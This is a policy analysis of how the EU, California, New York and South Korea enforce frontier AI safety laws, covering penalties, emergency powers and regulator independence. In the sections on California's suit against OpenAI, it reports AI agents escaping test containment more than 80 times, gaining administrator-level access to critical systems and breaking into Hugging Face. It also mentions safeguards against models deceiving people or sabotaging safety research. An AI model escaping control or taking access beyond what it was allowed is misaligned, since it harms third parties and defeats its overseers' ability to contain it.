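Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it. The section does not provide for warnings, corrective orders or injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). The attorney general can send a company a warning letter or negotiate a settlement, as in any dispute, but the company can refuse to change anything until a court rules.

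Starting in January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to sue over the same four kinds of violation. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The RAISE Act originally allowed $10 million and $30 million, but Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%.

DFS will itself be able to fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or inaccurate disclosure statement or for not paying its share of the office's costs. According to Davis Polk, DFS can also recover the unpaid amount, fees and costs.

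Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, so DFS would have no power to stop a developer that had filed correctly from releasing a dangerous model. A developer that refused to file would owe $365,000 a year, which is probably a small sum for a company of that size.

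### One developer under four laws

Consider a developer with $20 billion in worldwide annual turnover, which is about $634 a second.

| Enforcer | Maximum fine or penalty | Time the developer needs to earn it | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | $600 million (3% of turnover) | 11 days | Preliminary findings and a chance to respond |
| California attorney general | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes | Successful lawsuit |
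| New York attorney general, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes | Successful lawsuit |
| New York's DFS office, from January 2027 | $1,000 a day, for disclosure and payment failures only | Less than two seconds for each day's penalty | Notice and hearing |
| MSIT | KRW 30 million (about $21,000) | 33 seconds | For a breach of frontier safety duties, an order that the developer disobeys |

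Suppose the developer skips a safeguard that its framework requires, falsely states that it followed the framework, and then fails to report a critical safety incident. It has then committed three violations in both California and New York. The maximum penalty is $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, assuming that New York's higher figure applies to the second and third violations in the same lawsuit. A court might instead apply the higher figure only to companies that have already lost a case, which would reduce New York's maximum to $3 million. The higher total for the two states, $10 million, is 0.05% of the developer's turnover.

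The penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which neither state's law defines. A missing quarterly risk summary is easy to count, but a missing safeguard is harder. If a company ran three models without the safeguard for 90 days, a judge could find one violation (the decision to skip it), three (one for each model) or 270 (one for each model on each day). California's maximum would then be $1 million, $3 million or $270 million. The attorney general will presumably argue for a high number, and the first court to rule on the question will largely determine how large SB 53's penalties can be.

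How violations are counted matters less in the EU because the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover. The Commission can treat a long series of failures as one serious infringement and still impose a large fine.

### When a fine is too small to deter

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more from doing so than the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined.

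Suppose the $20 billion developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $1 billion a year, or about $19 million a week. Adding a safeguard that its framework requires would delay the release by a week. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying a penalty for skipping the safeguard, the penalty has to exceed about $77 million before the developer would expect to lose money by skipping it.

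The EU's maximum fine of $600 million is far above $77 million and would deter this developer even if the chance of paying it were only about 3%. California would need to prove 77 violations to reach $77 million, and New York would need to prove 27. In South Korea, the developer could pay the maximum fine about 900 times before using up the $19 million it gained by skipping the safeguard.

The example is crude because it treats revenue as profit and assumes the maximum fine, which enforcers rarely impose. It also leaves out the other consequences of getting caught. Business customers may cancel contracts, researchers may leave, and people harmed by the model may sue. For a company about to go public, a court's finding that it lied about safety could cost far more than $1 million. SB 53 probably relies more on these consequences than on its penalties.

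Reputational penalties work best when a violation becomes public and people understand why it matters. A company that quietly skipped an internal test would have little to fear from its customers. The size of the fine therefore matters most for hidden violations, which are also the least likely to be punished.

Fines work badly against catastrophic risk. A company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely will give little weight to the penalty for causing one, and if the disaster happens, claims for damages could bankrupt the company before any regulator collects. Fines are more useful for earlier failures, such as skipping a test or failing to report a model's escape. An enforcer also needs the power to stop a serious danger it discovers.

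### The first public allegation under SB 53

Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards at that level to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

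OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

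The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's position has a factual weakness. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. An official would need to examine those tests to decide whether its conclusion was reasonable.

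SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A judge could therefore reject OpenAI's reading of an ambiguous framework and find a violation even if the company sincerely believed that reading, although sincerity might reduce the penalty.

A company can avoid violating its safety framework by writing a vaguer one or changing it before a release. Large developers may amend their frameworks at any time if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan that it chooses and can change when necessary, and not to lie about it. A minimum standard set by the state would make vague frameworks less useful to the companies that write them.

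The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it appears to have brought no public case over the release. The office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, lacked the evidence to challenge it, or never opened an investigation. Its silence protects a company from publicity over an unproven accusation, but leaves other developers without guidance on how strictly the state will interpret their frameworks.

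### California's suit against OpenAI

California brought its main case over a frontier AI incident on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent; OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company; and up to 100 people or entities that the state has yet to name.

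Bonta relies on two long-standing parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The Civil Code lets public authorities "abate" such a nuisance, which means ending it and dealing with its causes.

The deception claim is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public assurances. According to Bonta, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it deliberately removed protections during those tests, used a testing environment with exploitable flaws and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company did not follow its internal policies.

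For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show a danger to the wider public. He argues that a future loss of control could affect any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from companies' unsafe experiments. His strongest evidence may be OpenAI's admission to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

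Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks civil penalties, which Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible.

That figure is far below SB 53's $1 million, but California courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of violations under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. It accepted a count of about 240,000 misleading communications under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising, at $1,250 each. At $2,500 each, 240,000 violations would cost OpenAI $600 million, the same as the EU maximum in the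 example above. If a court counted only the 80 losses of control, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. The state therefore has a strong financial reason to focus on what OpenAI told its many users.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

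Bonta describes that engagement very differently, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A lawsuit should help, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can settle disputes.

Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have had breakouts too, but it is a weak defence. Prosecutors often begin with one company, and a ruling on what counts as reasonable containment would put pressure on the others.

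### Why Bonta used general law

The front page of the complaint does not cite SB 53, and Bonta does not mention it in his introduction. SB 53 could still support the state's case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But the state has presented the case as being about deception and public danger.

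There are good reasons for that choice. As Constantin reported in August, the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53 also provides only for penalties, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. General law allows him to ask for such an order, and it clearly covers experiments on models that OpenAI never released.

Any state with similar consumer and nuisance laws could bring such a case, even without a law on frontier AI. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI under other legal theories, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT.

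But general law is a poor substitute for a safety regulator. It sets no standard for containing an AI agent, so a judge with no technical staff would have to work one out from the arguments of opposing experts. Public nuisance cases can also last for years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and the companies didn't settle until 2019, when they agreed to pay $305 million. Even if Bonta wins much faster, the models in the case will be long out of date.

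The suit also came after the damage. Bonta would have had a much weaker nuisance claim over the same poor monitoring if OpenAI's agents had never broken into another company. A frontier AI statute could make poor monitoring a violation in itself, but SB 53 does so only if the company's own framework promised better monitoring.

### The restructuring agreement

Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its competitors, because the company began as a nonprofit and California's attorney general oversees charitable assets in the state. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed to satisfy both Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated.

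Bonta cleared the plan after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments. These include a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Under the terms announced at the time, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's usual thresholds.

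The agreement could help Bonta in two ways. He can ask what the committee knew about the escaped agents and what it did, a more precise question than whether OpenAI was careless. If OpenAI broke a commitment, he could also ask a court to enforce the agreement without first proving that the company had deceived customers or endangered the public. The agreement works rather like the binding commitments that the Commission can accept under the AI Act.

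The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the intrusion. Any wider duty to review safety would be more relevant. The agreement also reflects an unusual history, and a legislature cannot rely on the same leverage across the industry, because Google and Meta have never needed a state's permission to stop being controlled by a charity.

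### Who can stop a dangerous model within days

Suppose officials learn that people are using a newly released model to attack hospital networks, and the developer refuses to take it offline.

In South Korea, MSIT could order the company to suspend the service that week. The ministry has kept its powers during the grace period for serious harms like this one. If the company ignored the order, the ministry could only fine it $21,000 and rely on whatever other pressure the government could apply.

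The European Commission could also act without going to court first. It normally has to give a provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but in urgent cases it can impose the measure first and hear the provider afterwards. An order to withdraw the model would apply in all 27 member states, and a provider that didn't comply could be fined 3% of turnover. It is unclear whether the Commission would move that fast, since it sent its first information requests in August and had taken no formal decision against a developer by early December.

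Cal OES and DFS could do little beyond warning other agencies and asking the company to stop. They would have to rely on their state's attorney general, who could seek an emergency court order under general law. California judges can hear a request for a temporary restraining order with only about a day's notice to the other side, and New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop repeated illegal business conduct on five days' notice. A company that defies a court order risks being held in contempt, a much stronger threat than South Korea's fine.

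| Body | Can it order a halt itself? | Shortest realistic route | Can it reach a model still in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Urgent order, with a hearing afterwards | Disputed |
| MSIT | Yes | Suspension order | Unclear; the power concerns services |
| California attorney general | No | Temporary restraining order from a judge | Yes, under general law |
| New York attorney general | No | Court order under general law | Probably, with a link to New York |
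| Cal OES and New York's DFS office | No | Referral to the attorney general | No |

In an American court, the attorney general would have difficulty producing the evidence needed to persuade a judge within a day or two that the model was dangerous and that the company was probably breaking the law. If hospitals were already under attack, their logs might be enough. If the danger had appeared only in a laboratory test, the state would need an expert who had seen the results, and neither Cal OES nor DFS has the power to obtain those results. The state would also have to identify a law that the company was breaking, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

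Bonta sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. That is a reasonable time for a complex lawsuit about past conduct, and it is weak evidence of how quickly his office could act in an emergency.

None of these orders would work well against a model whose weights the developer has already published. The Commission could make the developer take down its own copy, but people who had downloaded the model could keep running it. An enforcer therefore has to find the danger in an open-weight model before release, when the EU's authority is in dispute and state agencies have the least information.

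## Keeping the enforcer independent

Even an enforcer with strong powers may not use them if whoever controls its budget or leadership doesn't want it to. None of the five laws gives the frontier AI enforcer the protections that many countries give a central bank, such as a fixed term for its head and dismissal only for misconduct. The elected attorneys general come closest, but they depend on other agencies for much of their information about developers.

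| Body | Who chooses its head | Who pays | Also promotes AI? | Who can stop a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Yes | The Commission's leadership |
| MSIT | President | National budget | Yes | The minister |
| Cal OES | Governor, with the state Senate's approval | State budget | No | It has no cases to bring |
| New York's DFS office | It reports to a superintendent whom the governor appoints | Large frontier developers | No | The superintendent |
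| Attorneys general | Voters | State budget | No | The attorney general |

### The AI Office inside the Commission

The head of the AI Office is a Commission official who works under a director-general and a commissioner. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so neither France nor the United States can lawfully order the Commission to drop a case. But the AI Office's staff have no similar protection from the commissioners. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but that is far too drastic a response to a dispute about one AI company.

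Commissioners with other priorities have intervened in a technology case before. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine on Google over its advertising business, reportedly because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected during tariff negotiations. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The delay did little harm in a competition case that had already lasted years, but a few days could matter a great deal if the Commission were deciding whether to have a dangerous model withdrawn.

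The AI Office is also responsible for helping Europe's AI industry grow. It reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work to the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026, according to Uuk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Office, has "tech sovereignty" in her title, which in practice means reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

These aims conflict most obviously over Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned against strict rules. The attempt failed, but the AI Office may one day have to penalise a company that several governments want to succeed.

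Promoting the AI industry has some benefits for a regulator. Staff who work with developers learn how the industry operates, and a company may discuss a problem earlier with officials it already knows. The AI Office's separate safety unit keeps the people who assess dangerous models apart from those who fund AI projects. But both groups work for the same managers, who decide which group gets the next vacancy.

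### Trade pressure from Washington

On 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The total included €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct users to cheaper offers elsewhere, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026).

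The Commission knew that its fine on Google would anger the US government. Two days earlier, Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) had reported that American lawmakers wanted an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers discriminatory. New US tariffs were also imminent, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

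Within hours, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the fine a "real risk" to stable transatlantic trade, and Washington warned of "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, promised a Section 301 investigation and a substantial tariff, and predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). A Google spokesperson said the company appreciated the administration's engagement.

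As of early December, the promised investigation does not appear to have formally opened. In November, the US trade representative's office published Section 301 findings on manufacturing overcapacity in 14 economies, not on digital fines (USTR, 2026). The threat may still influence later decisions.

A tariff could cost Europe far more than the Commission collects in fines. The EU exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5.3 billion a year, six times the Google fine. American importers would pay it at first, but European carmakers and machinery firms would lose sales and complain to their governments. They could become the strongest opponents of enforcing AI safety rules, even though their businesses have nothing to do with AI safety.

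The AI Act is at least as exposed to this pressure as the DMA, because seven of the eight leading developers that sell in Europe are American. The US government can also pressure individuals. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined the social network X, the State Department barred former commissioner Thierry Breton, who had championed the EU's platform law, from entering the United States.

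The Commission fined Google despite the threats, which is good evidence that it can resist them. It is harder to tell whether the threats reduced the fine. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion, which means the fine was less than 0.3% of turnover, while the DMA allows up to 10%. The Commission may have had good legal reasons for the lower figure, but an outsider cannot tell whether the fine reflects those reasons or a wish to avoid a trade war.

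Supporters of strict enforcement have pushed in the other direction. Shortly before 2 August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, told Tech Policy Press that the signatories wanted this on record before the first decisions and that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

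The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain addressed their November open letter to the European Council, where national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them in arguing that full enforcement would also benefit European companies. National leaders cannot direct the Commission's cases, but they can decide whether to support the Commission when tariffs threaten their exporters.

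### What the AI Act requires of other bodies

The AI Act's wording on independence is stricter for national authorities than for the AI Office. Article 70 requires the authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It doesn't require them to be separate from government ministries, so an economics ministry that subsidises AI companies could also supervise their products if its officials acted impartially.

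EU privacy law protects regulators' independence more strongly. Under the GDPR, the members of a data-protection authority serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2014, the EU's highest court enforced similar protection under an earlier law when it ruled against Hungary for ending its data-protection supervisor's term early. The head of a national AI authority might not have this protection, unless the country had given the job to its data-protection authority.

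Members of the Scientific Panel have the strongest personal protection in the AI Act. They must be independent of AI providers, publish a declaration of their interests, and neither seek nor take instructions from anyone in their Panel work. The Commission chooses the members, which gives it some influence over the Panel's outlook. But once appointed, they can collectively send the AI Office an alert even if it is unwelcome.

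### South Korea's policy of minimum regulation

South Korea's science ministry (MSIT) has the clearest conflict of interest among the five enforcers. The president appoints the minister and can dismiss them at any time. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a Stimson Center paper, reports that lawmakers describe 80–90% of the Act as industry promotion.

Digital Today reports that South Korea's science ministry openly applied a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", with broad support for the industry and as few obligations and sanctions as possible. The ministry deferred fines to reduce the new law's initial impact and give companies time to adapt.

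Companies did need time. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 South Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply, and one lawmaker had proposed delaying the law until 2029. The ministry was partly responsible for their difficulty. It had promised draft rules by the end of June 2025 but published the first draft in September, and the formal comment period began only ten weeks before the law took effect.

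The startups mostly complain about labels and the definition of high-impact AI. Their complaints are a weak argument for a grace period on frontier safety, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can also afford legal advice. MSIT could have delayed the labelling fines while keeping its power to investigate frontier developers.

Civil-society groups object that the Act protects people too little and imposes few consequences on companies that ignore it. South Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear rules would create loopholes. Lee recommends higher penalties and a phased timetable instead of a longer grace period.

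In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, approves of the government's support for AI but considers the Act's regulation too blunt. It also identifies a problem for the ministry's independence. A committee under the president sets national AI strategy, and when it recommends changing a law or regulation, the responsible ministry must prepare a plan to do so. The people who plan the industry's growth can therefore press for weaker rules, and MSIT has to respond.

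ITIF proposes leaving regulation to the ministries that know each sector. That makes sense for medical devices and banking, but no sector ministry specialises in loss of control or AI-assisted cyberattacks, so frontier safety would probably stay with MSIT.

MSIT also pays for models that it might have to regulate. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national foundation models with government support. One was LG AI Research, whose former head, Bae Kyung-hoon, had become science minister a month earlier. If one of those models met the frontier criteria, the ministry would have to look for dangers in a project it had helped to fund, and it might have to delay that project.

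Foreign governments can pressure MSIT too. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. An order against an American developer could therefore lead to a trade dispute, while an order against a Korean one would damage the ministry's own programme.

### The split of the US Atomic Energy Commission

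The United States faced a similar conflict over nuclear power. From 1954 its Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety. By the early 1970s critics accused it of protecting the industry, and some of its own researchers questioned, at public hearings, emergency cooling systems that its leaders had defended.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, so it did not have to rely entirely on the promoters of nuclear power for safety evidence.

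That research office is the most useful part of the precedent for South Korea. If the National Assembly moved enforcement, including the power to investigate, out of MSIT, it would need to move the AI Safety Institute too. Otherwise, the new regulator would have to ask the ministry for its experts.

The precedent also shows the limits of reorganisation. Four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate found that the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had taken on many of the AEC's staff. Legal protection has limits too. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

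The split was easier in nuclear regulation than it would be in AI. The AEC had a large regulatory staff to separate, whereas South Korea's safety institute is small. Reactors also needed a licence to run, so the NRC had control over every plant from the start. A new AI regulator in Seoul would have the power to impose only small fines, and most of the companies it oversaw would be foreign.

South Korea has its own, more recent model in the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission shared privacy enforcement with other government bodies until 2020, when it became a separate agency with its own powers to investigate and fine. The National Assembly could create a similar agency for frontier AI without breaking up MSIT, though the new agency would need many more specialists than the country now employs on AI safety.

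### Governors and attorneys general

Cal OES answers to California's governor, who can dismiss its director at any time. This matters less than it would for a regulator because the office cannot punish anyone, but the office does control information. If a governor wanted to avoid embarrassing a large employer, Cal OES could interpret "critical safety incident" narrowly and send few reports to the attorney general. There is no evidence that this happened after the Hugging Face intrusion, and most of the statute's wording supported the office's conclusion in that case.

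The attorney general can sue without the governor's permission. But attorneys general often run for governor themselves, as Xavier Becerra did successfully in California, so they have an electoral reason to choose cases that voters will notice. A case about a chatbot that harmed a child would attract more votes than one about an inadequate test for biological weapons.

An attorney general is also less independent if the governor's agencies hold the evidence. Illinois reduces this problem by sending information to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James has begun to build her own sources. Her office publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September, and she announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit's staff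 will be able to look for violations themselves, even if DFS shares little.

The DFS office is closer to the governor. It reports to the superintendent of financial services, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee herself. DFS's reputation should help it resist pressure from companies. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a lawyer who advises on technology regulation, called DFS one of the country's "most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators". Another lawyer, Vivek Mohan, expected DFS to enforce filing and fee rules vigorously but was less sure about vaguer duties such as incident reporting.

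### New York's assessment on developers

Large frontier developers will fund the DFS office through a pro rata assessment, with each paying a share of the cost. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers split that equally, each would pay $1.25 million, about 0.006% of turnover for a company that turns over $20 billion. Because the industry covers the cost, a governor or legislature would save little by cutting the office's budget.

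Industry funding creates a conflict mainly when companies can choose their regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the lenders it supervised, attracted the mortgage lender Countrywide in 2007 after presenting itself as less demanding than other regulators. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. A frontier developer can't switch regulators this way, because New York's law applies to models used in the state wherever the developer is based.

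The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recovered most of its budget from nuclear companies since the early 1990s, which shows that industry funding of a regulator can last. Such funding also gives companies a reason to complain about every new staff position. Cybersecurity Law Report describes New York's assessment as covering the cost of administering the disclosure duties, so a developer might refuse to pay for technical research or model testing. The assessment also doesn't pay for the attorney general's lawsuits.

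### Campaign money, lobbying and local jobs

AI companies and their investors have spent most visibly on trying to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a group of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own fund for California's state elections. Not all of the industry's money favours weaker rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

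Andreessen Horowitz had already opposed the RAISE Act in the legislature. *RTFB*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill, says the firm circulated a memo against it and reportedly called legislators before both houses passed it. Later amendments weakened the bill, which is consistent with successful lobbying. But Hochul had other reasons to match California's law, and one supporter's account cannot establish what changed her mind.

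Campaign spending can also reach US state enforcers, because governors and attorneys general run for office. State limits restrict what a donor can give a candidate directly, but outside groups can spend as much as they like. South Korea bans companies from donating to politicians, and EU commissioners don't run for election. In Brussels, companies lobby instead. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying there.

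States also have an economic interest in the companies they regulate. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. When their employees sell shares, the state collects income tax that pays for schools and health care. Even Bonta treated OpenAI's location as a public benefit when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, listing a commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won.

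New York is trying to attract AI businesses too. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) counts more than 2,000 startups in the city and says Google, Amazon and OpenAI are opening offices there. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Hochul launched a $55 million AI research centre at Binghamton University around the time DFS began registering developers. DFS doesn't run the centre, so New York keeps promotion and regulation in separate agencies, although both answer to the governor.

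Hochul has also been willing to act against the industry. In July she imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centres (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The moratorium probably cost AI companies more than the RAISE Act will.

### Staff who move between companies and regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, and it can happen without bribery. Officials may go easy on a company they hope to join, or rely on its explanations because they have no others. They may also spend so much time with its staff that they start to share its view of which risks are realistic.

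Frontier AI is unusually prone to staff moving between companies and government because so few people know how to evaluate the models. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left government and joined Anthropic in 2025.

The author notes in *Trust but Verify* show how people move between these groups. Besides the contributor who joined Cal OES, Ziosi and colleagues list one who has gone to Anthropic and an advisory group member who now works at OpenAI. Two more have joined Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research.

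The contributor who went to Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the expert report that Newsom commissioned before SB 53. Nothing suggests that he or the others changed their advice to please a future employer. Still, a company that hires people who shaped a law gains their knowledge of what the drafters meant and whom to contact about it.

Banning regulators from hiring former company employees would make the problem worse. Without them, a regulator might accept a weak test because nobody on its staff had ever run a good one. Former employees may know where a developer keeps unflattering results and which safeguards its engineers distrust. They may also be harder on the company than an outsider would be, especially if they left over safety.

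The better response is to hire these people and control specific conflicts of interest. A new employee should sell any shares in AI companies or stay out of cases that could affect their value. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so an enforcer may have to keep a specialist off one developer's cases for years. The AI Office's safety team has fewer than 40 people, so a few such exclusions could leave it without a biologist for an important evaluation.

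Rules for departing staff vary. EU officials must tell the Commission about a new job for two years after leaving, and the Commission can impose conditions or forbid the move if the job conflicts with its interests. New York bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, and California has a similar one-year rule for many officials. Both state rules mostly restrict contact with the old agency, so a former official could still privately advise a developer on how that agency makes decisions.

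New York's first hire avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because he does not come from one of the large developers that the office will oversee. Marc Gilman, the office's deputy director, was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. His background is in law, however, and the office may have to recruit from the large developers to find people who can judge a model evaluation.

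### Challenging a decision to do nothing

A company fined by the AI Office can challenge the fine in court, but people who think the Office should have fined a company and didn't have far weaker options. EU law allows legal action against an institution that fails to act, but the AI Act mostly says that the Commission "may" use its powers, and courts usually respect that discretion. The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of maladministration but cannot order the Commission to open a case.

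American courts are similarly reluctant to make an attorney general sue. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation but could not sue over it. Voters can replace the attorney general at the next election, though they may never learn about a confidential report that the office ignored. In South Korea, the National Assembly questions ministries every autumn and the state audit board can examine their work, but neither body can take over a case.

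Enforcers could make their inaction easier to judge by publishing their reasons for closing important cases. The AI Act already requires the AI Office to give reasons when it rejects a national authority's request to act on a system that only the Office supervises. A similar duty for serious incidents would let outsiders tell whether officials closed a case because they lacked evidence or because it was inconvenient. The enforcer could leave out trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

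### Independence in actual decisions

A regulator's legal protections do not fully determine how independently it acts. The Commission fined Google during a trade dispute and then sent safety questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. But answering questions burdens a company much less than paying a fine or withdrawing a model, and by early December the Commission had made no formal decision under the AI Act that would show whether it was willing to require either.

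Bonta has gone further by suing OpenAI, despite its importance to California's economy and the promise to stay in the state that he had secured from it a year earlier. New York has continued to prepare for January despite the White House's objections, but DFS has no enforcement record on frontier AI yet. MSIT has had little chance to show independence because it deferred most investigations itself.

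Cases against local companies test an enforcer's independence from industry better than cases against foreign ones. Fining an American developer would show that the Commission can withstand pressure from Washington, but it might also please European competitors. If Mistral broke the rules, the Commission would instead face pressure to be lenient, as would MSIT if LG did. Of the enforcers with powers already in force, only California's attorney general has taken a leading developer from his own state to court over a frontier AI incident.
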